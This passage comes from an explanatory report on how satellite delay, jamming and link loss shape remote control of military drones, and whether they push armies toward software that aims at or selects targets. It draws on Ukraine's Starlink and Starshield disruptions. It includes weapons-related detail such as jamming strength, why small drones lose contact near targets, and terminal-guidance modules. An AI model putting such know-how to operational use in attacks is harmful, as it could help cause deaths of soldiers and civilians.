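More bandwidth can still reduce one part of the delay, the time it takes to send a picture. Suppose the encoder produces a complete picture of one million bits. The transmitter needs 0.2 seconds to send it at 5 megabits per second and 0.1 seconds at 10. Doubling the bandwidth again would save only 0.05 seconds more. At any bandwidth, the last bit then takes another 0.24 seconds to go up to a geostationary satellite and down again.

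Extra capacity also helps when a link is crowded. CorpWatch compares a crowded link to several people streaming films over one household connection. Dougherty and colleagues warn that an overloaded link may delay data or shut down, and that video is the most likely cause because it uses much more capacity than commands.

Air forces, though, have good reason to spend new capacity on better pictures. CorpWatch reports that the original camera turret needed 1 to 3 megabits per second and its successor up to 10, and that an analyst would need 45 megabits per second to tell whether a person is holding something the size of an AK-47. Baghal, in a student paper for the US Air Force, argues that satellite communications have not kept up with the data that new sensors produce. An upgrade could therefore give a crew a much sharper picture without reducing the delay.

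### Jitter

The delay also varies from moment to moment, which engineers call jitter. One picture may arrive after 0.7 seconds and the next after 0.9, because a router was busy or because a complete picture takes longer to send than just the changes from the previous one. The delay on commands sent back to the drone can vary in the same way.

Jitter can even make pictures arrive out of order. Dougherty and colleagues simulated this by drawing each picture's delay at random from a range, such as 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. When a picture with a short delay overtook one sent earlier, the model discarded one of the two.

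Low-orbit satellites add a source of jitter that geostationary ones largely avoid. Each satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so the link must keep switching to another. The changing distance has little effect. A satellite orbiting at 550 kilometres is about 1,100 kilometres away when it is 25 degrees above the horizon, which makes the round trip about 0.008 seconds longer than when it is directly overhead. Switching between satellites can have a larger effect if it delays or loses data.

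Switching between orbits produces a bigger jump in delay. Defense Advancement's *Multi-Orbit SATCOM Demonstrated Using MQ-9B SkyGuardian Drone* (2022) describes a test in which the link moved between geostationary satellites and others in medium Earth orbit, about 8,000 kilometres up. The companies called the switching smooth but published no delay figures. Even if no data went missing, the combined travel time for picture and command would change mid-flight from about 0.48 to 0.11 seconds, or back again.

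Receivers usually smooth out jitter with a buffer, which stores pictures briefly and plays them back at an even pace. This steadies the video but adds delay. If pictures take 0.6 to 0.9 seconds to arrive, the buffer must hold each one until it is 0.9 seconds old to show them all evenly. A shorter buffer reduces the delay but skips late pictures, so the video stutters. The link's average delay can therefore understate the delay the crew works with.

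## What delay does to flying and aiming

Steering an aircraft and aiming a camera both take continual small corrections, and the operator has to see the effect of each one to judge the next. A delay of a second or two may make either job impossible to do by hand. It has much less effect on a decision the operator makes only once.

### Why a delayed operator over-corrects

Suppose an operator is manually keeping the crosshairs on a moving vehicle over a satellite link with a round-trip delay of 1.5 seconds, an illustrative figure since published delays vary widely. The crosshairs drift left, so the operator pushes the stick right. Nothing changes on the screen, so the operator concludes that the push was too small and pushes harder. Then both pushes take effect, the crosshairs swing past the vehicle, and the operator starts again in the other direction.

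Much shorter delays also have a measurable effect. *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (2018) cites experiments in which people overshot and oscillated with a round-trip delay of 0.05 seconds. Pilots aboard their aircraft can also get into such oscillations. National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) analyses an aircraft prone to them, in which pilot and aircraft together would oscillate about once a second at the edge of stability.

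The theory of how people track a moving mark grew out of military work during and after the Second World War, including work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, according to *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009). Its standard form is the "crossover model", which McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, set out for NATO. People adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together tend to follow one simple rule:

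speed of correction = ω × (the error τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the total delay in seconds, and ω measures how fast the operator corrects, in radians per second. If ω is 2 and the crosshairs are 10 metres off, they move back at 20 metres per second. A higher ω removes errors sooner but makes overshooting more likely.

To see how much delay the operator can tolerate, imagine that the error swings from side to side in a regular wave. One full swing there and back is 2π radians. The corrections take time to add up, which puts them a quarter of a swing (π/2) behind the error. The delay puts them a further ωτ behind. If the total lag reaches half a swing (π), each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and pushes it further in the wrong direction. The distance from that point is the phase margin:

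phase margin = π − π/2 − ωτ = π/2 − ωτ

At a margin of zero, the crosshairs swing back and forth indefinitely, and each full swing takes four times the total delay. Below zero, the swings grow. Engineers therefore want some margin in hand, and 45 degrees (π/4) is a common choice. This gives a limit on how fast the operator can correct:

ω = (π/2 − π/4) ÷ τ ≈ 0.785 ÷ τ

### What the model allows over different links

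The total delay includes the pilot's own delay as well as the link's. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical for a human pilot. In McRuer and Krendel's report, the example pilot's delay ranged from 0.07 to 0.43 seconds, depending on the vehicle, and was longest when flying the vehicle required him to anticipate. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) includes both transport delays and the lag of nerves and muscles in its delay term τ, so the link's delay adds to the pilot's.

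If the operator takes 0.25 seconds to react, a link delay of 0.05 seconds brings the total delay τ to 0.30 seconds and allows a crossover frequency of about 2.6 radians per second. A link delay of 1.5 seconds raises τ to 1.75 seconds and lowers the allowed frequency to about 0.45 radians per second. To stay equally stable, the operator with the longer delay has to make corrections about one-sixth as strong for the same error.

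McRuer and Krendel also give a rule of thumb for the error that remains, the "one-third law". For a target that wanders irregularly, with no movement faster than ωₜ,

(typical error ÷ typical movement of the target)² ≈ ⅓ × (ωₜ ÷ ω)²

The last column of the table applies this law to a target whose quickest swings take about half a minute (ωₜ = 0.2).

| Link delay | Total delay with a 0.25 s human delay | Fastest correction with a 45° margin | Correction rate at which control becomes unstable | Typical error, as a share of the target's movement |
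|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.30 s | 2.6 rad/s | 5.2 rad/s | 4% |
| 0.4 s | 0.65 s | 1.2 rad/s | 2.4 rad/s | 10% |
| 0.9 s | 1.15 s | 0.68 rad/s | 1.4 rad/s | 17% |
| 1.5 s | 1.75 s | 0.45 rad/s | 0.90 rad/s | 26% |

The 0.4-second delay is plausible for a low-orbit link, and the 0.9-second delay for a geostationary one, if processing takes 0.3 seconds and the signal also crosses 9,000 kilometres of fibre in each direction.

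These numbers apply to a person who reacts continuously to an error that looks random. Real operators can do better when the target moves predictably, because they can aim ahead of it, and can do worse if the delay keeps changing. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) notes that people can adapt to delay only as far as they can predict the results of their actions, and that both the size and the variability of the delay affect how well they adapt.

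### How far the target moves

In 1.5 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 22.5 metres, and a person walking at 5.4 kilometres an hour covers 2.25 metres. If the operator pointed a weapon at where the vehicle appeared on the screen, it would be pointing at empty road by the time the command took effect. A weapon aimed the same way at the walker would miss by a couple of metres, but the explosion might still reach them.

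Software can largely remove this error when the target holds a steady course, since the distance is speed multiplied by delay. The remaining error comes from unexpected changes in the target's motion. If a driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared during a 1.5-second delay, the vehicle ends up ½ × 5 × 1.5², or about 5.6 metres, short of the predicted spot. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the same braking produces an error of 2.5 centimetres. The error grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts it to a quarter.

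### What happened when people tried it

In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at MIT had people use a remote manipulator to pick up a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. The operators made a small movement, waited to see where the manipulator had ended up, and then made another, rather than steering continuously. This "move and wait" strategy avoids the growing swings but takes longer. The total was roughly the time the task took without delay, plus one delay and one reaction time for every corrective movement. So a ten-second task with five corrections takes about 21.5 seconds with a delay of 2.1 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Later work in Sheridan's group found that delay did the most harm to the parts of a task that needed the greatest precision.

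Like a truck on a road, a Reaper keeps moving while its operator waits, because it has to move to stay in the air. Experiments with moving vehicles are therefore a better guide to drones than experiments with manipulators, which stay still during the delay.

In *Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Zingale and Taylor, 2015), a US Federal Aviation Administration study, 11 drone pilots took off and landed in a simulator with little automation. Each run had a delay of 0.18, 0.494, 0.75 or 1.026 seconds, and half the runs had crosswinds. As the delay grew, the pilots strayed further from the flight pattern and rated the aircraft as harder to handle. Both pilot and aircraft performed worse than in the baseline condition when the delay exceeded 0.494 seconds. Signal travel over a geostationary link takes about half a second, before any processing.

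Ground robots show a similar pattern at shorter delays. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked 10 people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 0.5 seconds. They first found a significant loss of both speed and accuracy between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, in a way that suggests the participants were already working harder. They also slowed down as the delay grew, apparently to keep control. Ten people are too few to fix a threshold precisely, and the study may have missed losses of speed or accuracy at shorter delays.

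One drone experiment appears to conflict with this evidence. In *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (Zhao, Allison and colleagues, 2018), nine people steered a simulated quadcopter through 100 gates by tilting their heads. Across "latencies" from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds, only the time to finish the course changed significantly. Collisions and missed gates showed no clear pattern, and practice from one day to the next made more difference than latency.

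But latency in that experiment meant the time the quadcopter took to reach the tilt the pilot had asked for. The quadcopter began to tilt at once, so the pilot could see the command working and ease off. Over a satellite link, the pilot sees no response until the delay has passed. The result is therefore good evidence that people can learn to fly a sluggish aircraft, but weak evidence that they can fly a responsive one over a slow link.

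Trained pilots can at least attempt a landing with a delay as long as two seconds. In *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings*, Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots guide a simulated drone through a path of rings towards an unfamiliar airport. All the scored flights had the same delay, so the experiment does not measure how much the delay harmed performance, but it does show that the pilots judged their own accuracy poorly. The workload they reported during the flight had a correlation of only 0.42 with their distance from the centre of the rings, and the two questionnaires they filled in afterwards correlated with it even more weakly.

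Delay also impairs control by computers. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) replaced the driver of a simulated car with a program that used delayed video to stay in its lane. The program behaved identically in each of 30 runs per condition, so changes in performance came from the delay. As the video delay increased, the car wandered further from its lane. Extra delay on the commands made the car less stable and caused more runs to end early. An air force that replaced its pilots in Nevada with even a very capable computer there would therefore still have much of the same problem, and would have to put the computer on the aircraft to avoid it.

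### Moving the fast corrections on board

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed handling the delay with what engineers call supervisory control. The person sends an occasional instruction over the slow link, such as "hold this point" or "land here", and a computer on the machine makes the rapid corrections needed to carry it out. The link doesn't delay these corrections because they never cross it.

By the same formula, an onboard system with an illustrative total delay of 0.05 seconds can correct at about 16 radians per second with a 45-degree margin. That is 35 times as fast as the operator with a 1.5-second link. The image tracker in a Reaper's camera turret works this way, and so does software that homes in on a target a person has marked.

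*A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) describes a small demonstration in which people tried to steer a ground robot through a doorway. With a delay and no software assistance, people found the robot almost impossible to control accurately. When the software blended its own steering with theirs, they got through the doorway, though more slowly than without the delay. The unassisted comparison was informal, so it doesn't show how much the software helped.

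A less drastic remedy is to leave the person in control and add a predictive display, which shows where the vehicle is likely to be once the latest commands take effect. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) reports an experiment by Dybvik in which such a display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20 percent. The display can predict the movement of the operator's own vehicle fairly well, because the software has the commands and a model of how the vehicle responds. Prediction is less useful for aiming at people than for flying, because the software has no such information about other people, such as a driver who is about to brake or a child behind a wall.

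### Landing a Reaper by satellite

The MQ-9 Reaper has already been through this change. A local crew landed it by line-of-sight radio because the delay in satellite control could make a pilot overshoot, and there is little room for that close to the ground. At altitude, an error of a few metres hardly mattered.

Automatic take-off and landing removed the need for fast manual control near the runway. The distant crew commands the landing, and the autopilot makes the corrections on the way down. If the crew has to intervene, the link still delays its command, so it is better off telling the aircraft to break off and climb away than trying to correct the last few metres by hand.

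Take-off and landing by satellite control spread over several years. On 4 December 2018, General Atomics flew a complete mission with an MQ-9B, a later version of the Reaper, without a local cockpit. According to the company's release, published by ASDNews as *GA-ASI Demos SATCOM Launch & Recovery for MQ-9B*, a person on site used a laptop for the checks and engine start. A remote crew then taxied the aircraft by satellite and ordered an automatic take-off and landing. In 2021, an Air Force test squadron also operated without local ground control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The following year, airmen used the method to move a Reaper from Hawaii to Guam and on to Palau. SatNews reported in July 2024 that an all-Marine crew had used it with a Marine Corps Reaper for the first time.

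Besides making landings safer, automatic take-off and landing has let the armed forces deploy with fewer people and less equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine says a deployment used to need about 55 maintainers, along with ground stations and antennas, and that exercises have since managed with 10 people and a pallet and a half of equipment. Munguia writes that one Reaper wing intends to stop manual take-offs and landings altogether but has not set a date.

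The Air Force automated one of the hardest pieces of flying because of delay, and left target selection with the crew.

### Does delay force machines to choose targets?

Satellite delay affects aiming at a target very differently from choosing one. A person thousands of kilometres away can't keep up with some parts of a fight, and people sometimes argue that the machine must therefore take over, making lethal autonomy unavoidable. But "take over" here covers both aiming and choosing.

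The effect of the delay depends on how many round trips over the satellite link a task requires. Holding crosshairs on a moving vehicle by hand takes continuous corrections, and the delay affects each one. Selecting a target may need only a few exchanges. If a crew needs ten fresh looks at a vehicle, one after another, before deciding what it is, a 1.5-second delay adds 15 seconds. Approval alone takes at least a few minutes in Thompson's account of American strikes, and even three minutes is 120 times as long as the delay.

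Satellite delay is therefore a strong reason to automate aiming but a weak reason to automate target selection. An air force that wanted faster strikes would save far more time by shortening the chain of approval than by removing the satellite link. Whether it should shorten that chain depends on staffing, law and the risk of error.

### Where the argument from delay is stronger

Some targets are visible only briefly. If a vehicle crosses a 45-metre gap between two buildings at 15 metres per second, it is in view of the camera for three seconds. A 1.5-second delay leaves the operator 1.5 seconds to recognise the vehicle and decide, while a 0.4-second delay leaves 2.6 seconds. Software on board could use nearly all three seconds, and might select a target that a remote operator would miss.

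This matters less than it seems for a Reaper, because its missile may need about half a minute to arrive. Selecting the vehicle a second sooner helps little if the aircraft can't keep it in view until impact. The case for letting software select the target is stronger when the munition is already close. Even then, the operator may have identified the vehicle before it reached the gap, so the software would only have to find it again. If nobody had seen the vehicle before, the software would be choosing whom to kill from a three-second glimpse, when it seems most likely to misidentify the vehicle. An armed force might reasonably accept losing the chance to strike in that case.

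Air combat is a harder case. Thirtyacre had people with air-to-air combat experience fight simulated close-range duels, with delays from zero to 1.25 seconds between their input and the aircraft's response. Between no delay and the longest delay, their average combat score fell from 0.539 to 0.133 in duels that began at high speed, and from 0.659 to 0.189 in duels that began at low speed. Drops of over 70 percent would be hard to make up with better training, and are a strong reason to let software fly the aircraft in a close fight.

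These results are still about flying, since each duel had one opponent and the participants didn't have to pick a target. A person could designate an enemy aircraft before the fight and leave the manoeuvring and the timing of the shot to software. That works less well when several friendly and enemy aircraft mix at close range and the best target changes every few seconds. By the time a distant operator picks one, it may have moved out of reach while another has moved into a firing position. This is probably the best argument for letting software select targets because of delay. Commanders could narrow the software's choice by approving a specific group of enemy aircraft beforehand, but the software would then have to keep track of which aircraft belonged to that group.

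The scene can also change after the camera captures the picture the operator sees. Suppose a 1.5-second delay is split evenly between sending the picture to the operator and sending the command back. If the operator sees an empty road and commits to the attack, the command arrives 1.5 seconds, plus the operator's reaction time, after the camera recorded the road as empty. A person who was out of view may have stepped into the open by then, so even a careful decision can rest on outdated information.

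This is a good argument for letting on-board software stop an attack, but a much weaker one for letting it start one. If a program can only break off an attack, its mistakes make the attacker miss a target. It would still have to recognise civilians in poor light and from odd angles, and it would sometimes fail, so the operator couldn't assume the area was clear just because the program hadn't broken off the attack. If it could also switch to another vehicle after breaking off, it would be selecting targets.

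Delay may also lead indirectly to machines selecting targets. Once software handles the time-critical tasks, one crew can supervise several aircraft, and commanders have an obvious incentive to allow this. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) describes how supervisors can become overwhelmed when many drones need attention at once, and bored and less alert when little is happening. Poorly designed controls add to the risk, and in one case remote operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. A supervisor who has six video feeds and a few seconds for each may accept whatever target the software proposes. That outcome would result far more from the decision to give one person six aircraft than from the satellite delay.

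## Jamming, lost links and dependence on satellites

When a drone loses its link, the operator can no longer hold fire, correct the aim or call the drone back, all of which are still possible over a slow link, though a second or two late. Someone must have made every remaining decision in advance or left it to software.

Outages can also last much longer than delays. In October 2026 a Ukrainian army corps reported that a pilot's satellite link had dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of 110 to 120 kilometres an hour (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*). A drone at that speed would travel 300 to 670 metres while nobody could steer it. With a working link and a round-trip delay of 0.4 seconds, plausible for a low-orbit satellite, it would travel about 13 metres before a command took effect.

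A drone that loses its link before an attack can break off, carry on towards a target that a person has already marked, or search for a target of its own. Only the third option makes it an autonomous weapon. Breaking off is the most cautious option, but it lets anyone with a working jammer protect a target. Carrying on keeps the operator's choice of target but removes the chance to cancel the attack.

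### What a large drone does when its link fails

The crew of a large remotely piloted aircraft loads a lost-link plan before take-off and can update it during the flight. If the signal stays away for longer than a set time, the autopilot follows the plan. Details vary, but the usual sequence is:

1. The aircraft holds its course briefly in case the signal returns.
2. It goes to a safe height and follows a route that keeps it clear of other aircraft and, where possible, of towns.
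3. It circles at a chosen point while its radio equipment tries to reconnect.
4. If that fails, it flies back towards its base, where a local crew can take over by line-of-sight link, or it lands automatically.

This plan covers flying but not attacking. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from attacking a target after losing their link unless an operator had already selected it.

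The plan also requires the aircraft to determine its position. Satellite navigation uses different signals from the control link, and an enemy may jam both. The aircraft can then estimate its position from its motion sensors, but the error grows with time.

The worst moment to lose the link is after firing. If the link fails during the half-minute a laser-guided missile is in the air, the camera turret may keep the laser on the target, but the crew can no longer divert the missile by moving the laser to an empty field if a civilian appears.

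### Why small drones lose contact near the target

FPV drones often lose their link in the last moments of an attack, partly because they descend and their radios need a fairly clear line between the two antennas. For example, a pilot's antenna might stand 10 metres above flat ground, 10 kilometres from the target, with a row of 15-metre trees 500 metres in front of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops would pass about 15 metres above the target. A drone that crosses the trees and descends to 5 metres would be below that line for most of the last 500 metres, which take 25 seconds to fly at 20 metres per second. Radio waves bend slightly around obstacles, so the picture may break up before it disappears.

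Jamming makes this worse. A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver can't use it, and its effect depends heavily on distance, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. Halfway between the pilot and a jammer of equal power beside the target, the drone receives both equally strongly. When the drone is 100 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the jammer's signal is

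(10,000 ÷ 100)² = 10,000 times as strong.

Jamming drowns out the pilot's commands at the drone's receiver. The drone sends its picture back to the pilot, so a jammer has to drown out that signal at the pilot's receiver. The jammer and the drone are about equally far from the pilot, but the drone's small transmitter is probably weaker.

The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in 2024 that Russian forces had placed jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, making it hard to keep contact with drones after launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Software that takes over for the last few hundred metres doesn't help a drone that loses its link long before then.

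### Four answers in use in Ukraine

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Both sides have responded in four main ways, often in combination.

| Answer | What it solves | Cost | Main limits | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
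| Fibre-optic cable | Radio jamming, and obstacles that block radio | The spool's weight, which leaves less for the warhead | The cable's length, and the risk that it snags or breaks | Pilot |
| Mesh network | Distance and obstacles | Extra drones to relay signals | It still uses radio, and many drones may rely on one relay | Pilot |
| Satellite terminal | Distance and obstacles, and much jamming from the ground | A subscription, and a terminal lost with every one-way drone | Whoever runs the network can restrict it | Pilot |
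| Onboard autonomy | Loss of any link | A small computer and sometimes an extra camera | Recognition errors, and no way to cancel without a link | Pilot, if the link lasts long enough to mark a target; otherwise software |

Fibre-optic drones spread quickly because they were simple. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both sides had struggled with machine vision (software that memorises an image of a target and follows it) and had turned to making fibre-optic drones in quantity. In one video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A fibre-optic cable gives the pilot a clear picture and control until impact. But the pilot has to stay within a cable's length of the target, so the cable does little to move pilots out of danger.

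In a mesh network, nearby drones pass signals to one another, so a drone behind a hill needs contact only with the next drone, not its pilot. Russia began using such networks in 2025. Ukraine has combined them with satellites, and Stanciuc describes strikes in which a single drone with a satellite terminal relayed signals for a mesh of others. This let them reach targets behind Russian jamming but made the whole group depend on one terminal. A commander said that his unit's strikes, including those relayed this way, stopped when speed limits took effect on satellite links in October 2026.

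Most satellite-linked drones in this war have used Starlink, the American company SpaceX's internet network of more than 11,000 satellites in low Earth orbit. A satellite link can reach a drone when hills block the pilot's direct radio signal, and it lets the pilot work from almost anywhere. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), short-range FPV drones rely on radio links with a range of roughly 15 kilometres, while Ukraine built new satellite-controlled drones for missions of 50 to 200 kilometres.

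A satellite terminal can also give a person more control over a one-way attack drone, because the operator can look at the target, redirect the drone or call it off. Both sides in the American and Israeli war with Iran have launched cheap attack drones by the thousand, according to The Cipher Brief. How much control the operators of these drones have after launch depends on the link each version carries.

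Onboard autonomy can be cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module that keeps a drone locked onto its target. Hindustan Times reports the company's claims that the module costs from 150 dollars, adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone and makes hits two to five times as frequent. At the least favourable end of those ranges, a drone costs 20 percent more and hits twice as often, which cuts the cost per hit by 40 percent. These are the seller's figures, and the gain would depend on how often drones were losing their links without the module.

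In battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press for its article *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. This matters less if the pilot has already marked the target, because the software then only has to follow it.

### How Russia lost Starlink in February 2026

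Russian forces obtained thousands of Starlink terminals on the black market, although SpaceX did not permit them to use the service. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that by late 2025, videos regularly showed Russian drones, apparently controlled through Starlink, hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly steered this way hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region and killed six people, only one of them a serviceman.

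By 31 January, Ukraine had begun blocking terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. Speed is a crude way to identify drones, but it works fairly well because a terminal in a dugout doesn't move. The block also cuts off friendly drones. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister announced a whitelist, a register of verified terminals that could stay connected while all others in the country lost service. SpaceX helped implement it.

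The Insider reports that Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, in their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. The timing suggests that the cut-off helped, though other factors may also have contributed. However, blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network* describes the Russian weakness as temporary and says that Russia continued its offensive.

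Russian forces first tried to get back onto Starlink. *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026) reports that they advertised for people inside Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. They also had substitutes, including fibre-optic lines on the ground and radio bridges between fixed points, but none was as fast and convenient as Starlink. Russia's own satellite service had only a few geostationary satellites. For drones, Russia relied more on the mesh networks it had begun using the year before.

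These measures all replaced one link with another. Russia also had drones that needed no link to an operator. In July 2026 one of these drones killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and its software had probably chosen the target. The loss of Starlink may have made such weapons more attractive to Russia, but it can't have been the original reason for developing them. In May 2025, nine months before the cut-off, the Institute for the Study of War described Russian drones that reportedly selected their own targets.

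### Who controls Starshield

Ukraine ran into the same problem in October 2026. Its faster drones relied on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which uses Starlink's satellites with extra security. SpaceX runs the network and the US Defense Department pays for Ukraine's service, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026). Commercial Starlink could not replace Starshield on fast drones because of its speed limit in Ukraine, which an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky put at 70 to 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*.

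On the night of 13–14 October, Starshield links in Ukraine began to fail without warning at speeds above 161 kilometres an hour (100 miles an hour). Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that connections were stable again at more than 400 kilometres an hour, according to The Indian Express's *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). The limit returned around 9 November. By late November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, two Ukrainian military sources said in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that the country could use the satellite system but still faced a speed limit, according to UA.News's *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.

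The people involved contradict one another about who ordered the limits:

- Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, says that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits on speed.
- Reuters, citing unnamed officials, reported that the October order came from inside the White House. One senior official told Reuters that it did not come from the president, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).
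- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself ordered the October limits and that President Donald Trump later asked him to lift them. Trump has denied responsibility.
- Zelensky said in November that SpaceX had told his defence ministry it was imposing no restrictions and that the fault was technical. SpaceX called his account false.

A purely technical fault seems unlikely. Ukraine drove Starshield terminals into other European countries and found that they worked normally at speed there, and a fault would probably not stop at the edge of occupied territory. SpaceX operates the network, so it must at least be able to apply a limit, but that doesn't show who told it to. Zelensky's answer to the BBC was "Technically SpaceX, politically, I don't know".

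American institutions have not cleared this up either. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the October disruption and relayed the view that it was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, according to an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Jim Himes, a senior congressional Democrat on intelligence matters, warned that lawmakers could not keep funding government systems that the government did not fully control, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ cảnh báo xét lại ngân sách cho SpaceX* (2026). Whether SpaceX or Washington controls the link, the practical result for a Ukrainian drone pilot is the same, because neither answers to Ukraine's commanders.

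### What the speed limit did to Ukraine's drones

The speed limit had little effect on radio-controlled short-range FPV drones or on ground units with stationary terminals. It severely hampered interceptor drones, because the Russian jet-powered drones they chase fly at about 400 kilometres an hour. An interceptor held to 161 kilometres an hour falls about 4 kilometres further behind every minute.

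Drones that attack Russian supply lines can still fly below the speed limit, but they normally fly about twice as fast, according to a Kyiv Post correspondent's estimate cited by TechRadar. At the limit, a drone crossing 100 kilometres of occupied territory would be within reach of Russian air defences for 37 minutes instead of 19. The correspondent said that the October limit in effect shut the campaign down. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reported that crews were still flying in November but often needed more drones to hit one target. The campaign therefore appears to have become more expensive and less effective, but not to have ended.

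Crews also tried other links. Interceptor operators went back to older radio, and some teams tried mesh networks, mobile phone networks and an Israeli satellite provider, according to HeadTopics' *Selenskyj*, a summary of a newspaper report. A Ukrainian analyst quoted there said all of these had clear drawbacks compared with Starshield. Starshield's price may also be an obstacle. Minval Politika's *Украина нарушила запрет Маска*, a second-hand account of reporting by The Atlantic, puts it at up to 25,000 dollars a month per terminal, compared with as little as 30 dollars for ordinary Starlink.

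A government that controls the network an ally's drones rely on can stop the ally from steering them in a particular place, which some people may welcome as a restraint. But a drone already in the air can still explode somewhere after the link is cut, and its operator can no longer watch the target or call off the attack. Cutting the link also gives the drone's owner a reason to buy weapons that need no operator after launch.

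### Has jamming done more than delay to drive autonomy?

Jamming is the best-documented reason for automating the last part of an attack. The Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine pursued machine vision because drones were losing their signal and failing to reach their targets. Euromaidan Press, which interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, soldiers and analysts, lists resistance to jamming first among the reasons for wanting autonomous weapons.

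Danger to operators is another reason. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. That is an extreme case, but drone crews are clearly priority targets for Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His near-term aim was for operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and his final goal was full autonomy. Danger to crews is therefore an argument for longer links first, and for autonomy mainly when those links can't be trusted.

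The shortage of soldiers is a more direct reason than unreliable links to let software select targets, because it leaves fewer people to watch each drone. Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, according to The Cipher Brief, and a better link would not ease that shortage.

These accounts barely mention satellite delay. Most short-range drones don't use a satellite, and Starlink's satellites are low enough to add little delay. When the accounts discuss speed, it is mostly in relation to defence against mass drone attacks. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception could lead to deaths. The difficulty is the number of incoming drones and the speed of human reactions, and it would remain even if the link had no delay.

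It is hard to say how much each cause has contributed, especially as some of the people giving these explanations sell autonomy software. Jamming pushed both armies towards fibre, Russia turned to mesh networks and ground cables when it lost Starlink, and Ukrainian crews went back to radio when Starshield slowed down. Both armies were working on autonomy throughout, but their first response to losing a link was usually to find another one, which left a person choosing the target.

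Jamming also justifies less autonomy than people often suppose. If the link lasts until the pilot has marked a vehicle, software only has to follow that vehicle. If jammers at the front line cut the link soon after launch, the pilot never sees the target. The army then has to control the drone by cable or satellite, send it to a fixed point, or let software choose the target. Commanders are most likely to let software choose when every available link has become less reliable than the software, and restrictions on satellite service make that happen sooner.

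## How a drone homes in on a target a person has marked

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack after it loses its link to the pilot, if the pilot marked a target beforehand. Soldiers call it last-mile autonomy, although the distance is usually much less than a mile. With The Fourth Law's module, an onboard computer flies the last 500 metres, according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone*.

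### From the pilot's mark to impact

The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand and looks for a target through its camera. In an example The Fourth Law showed CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying.

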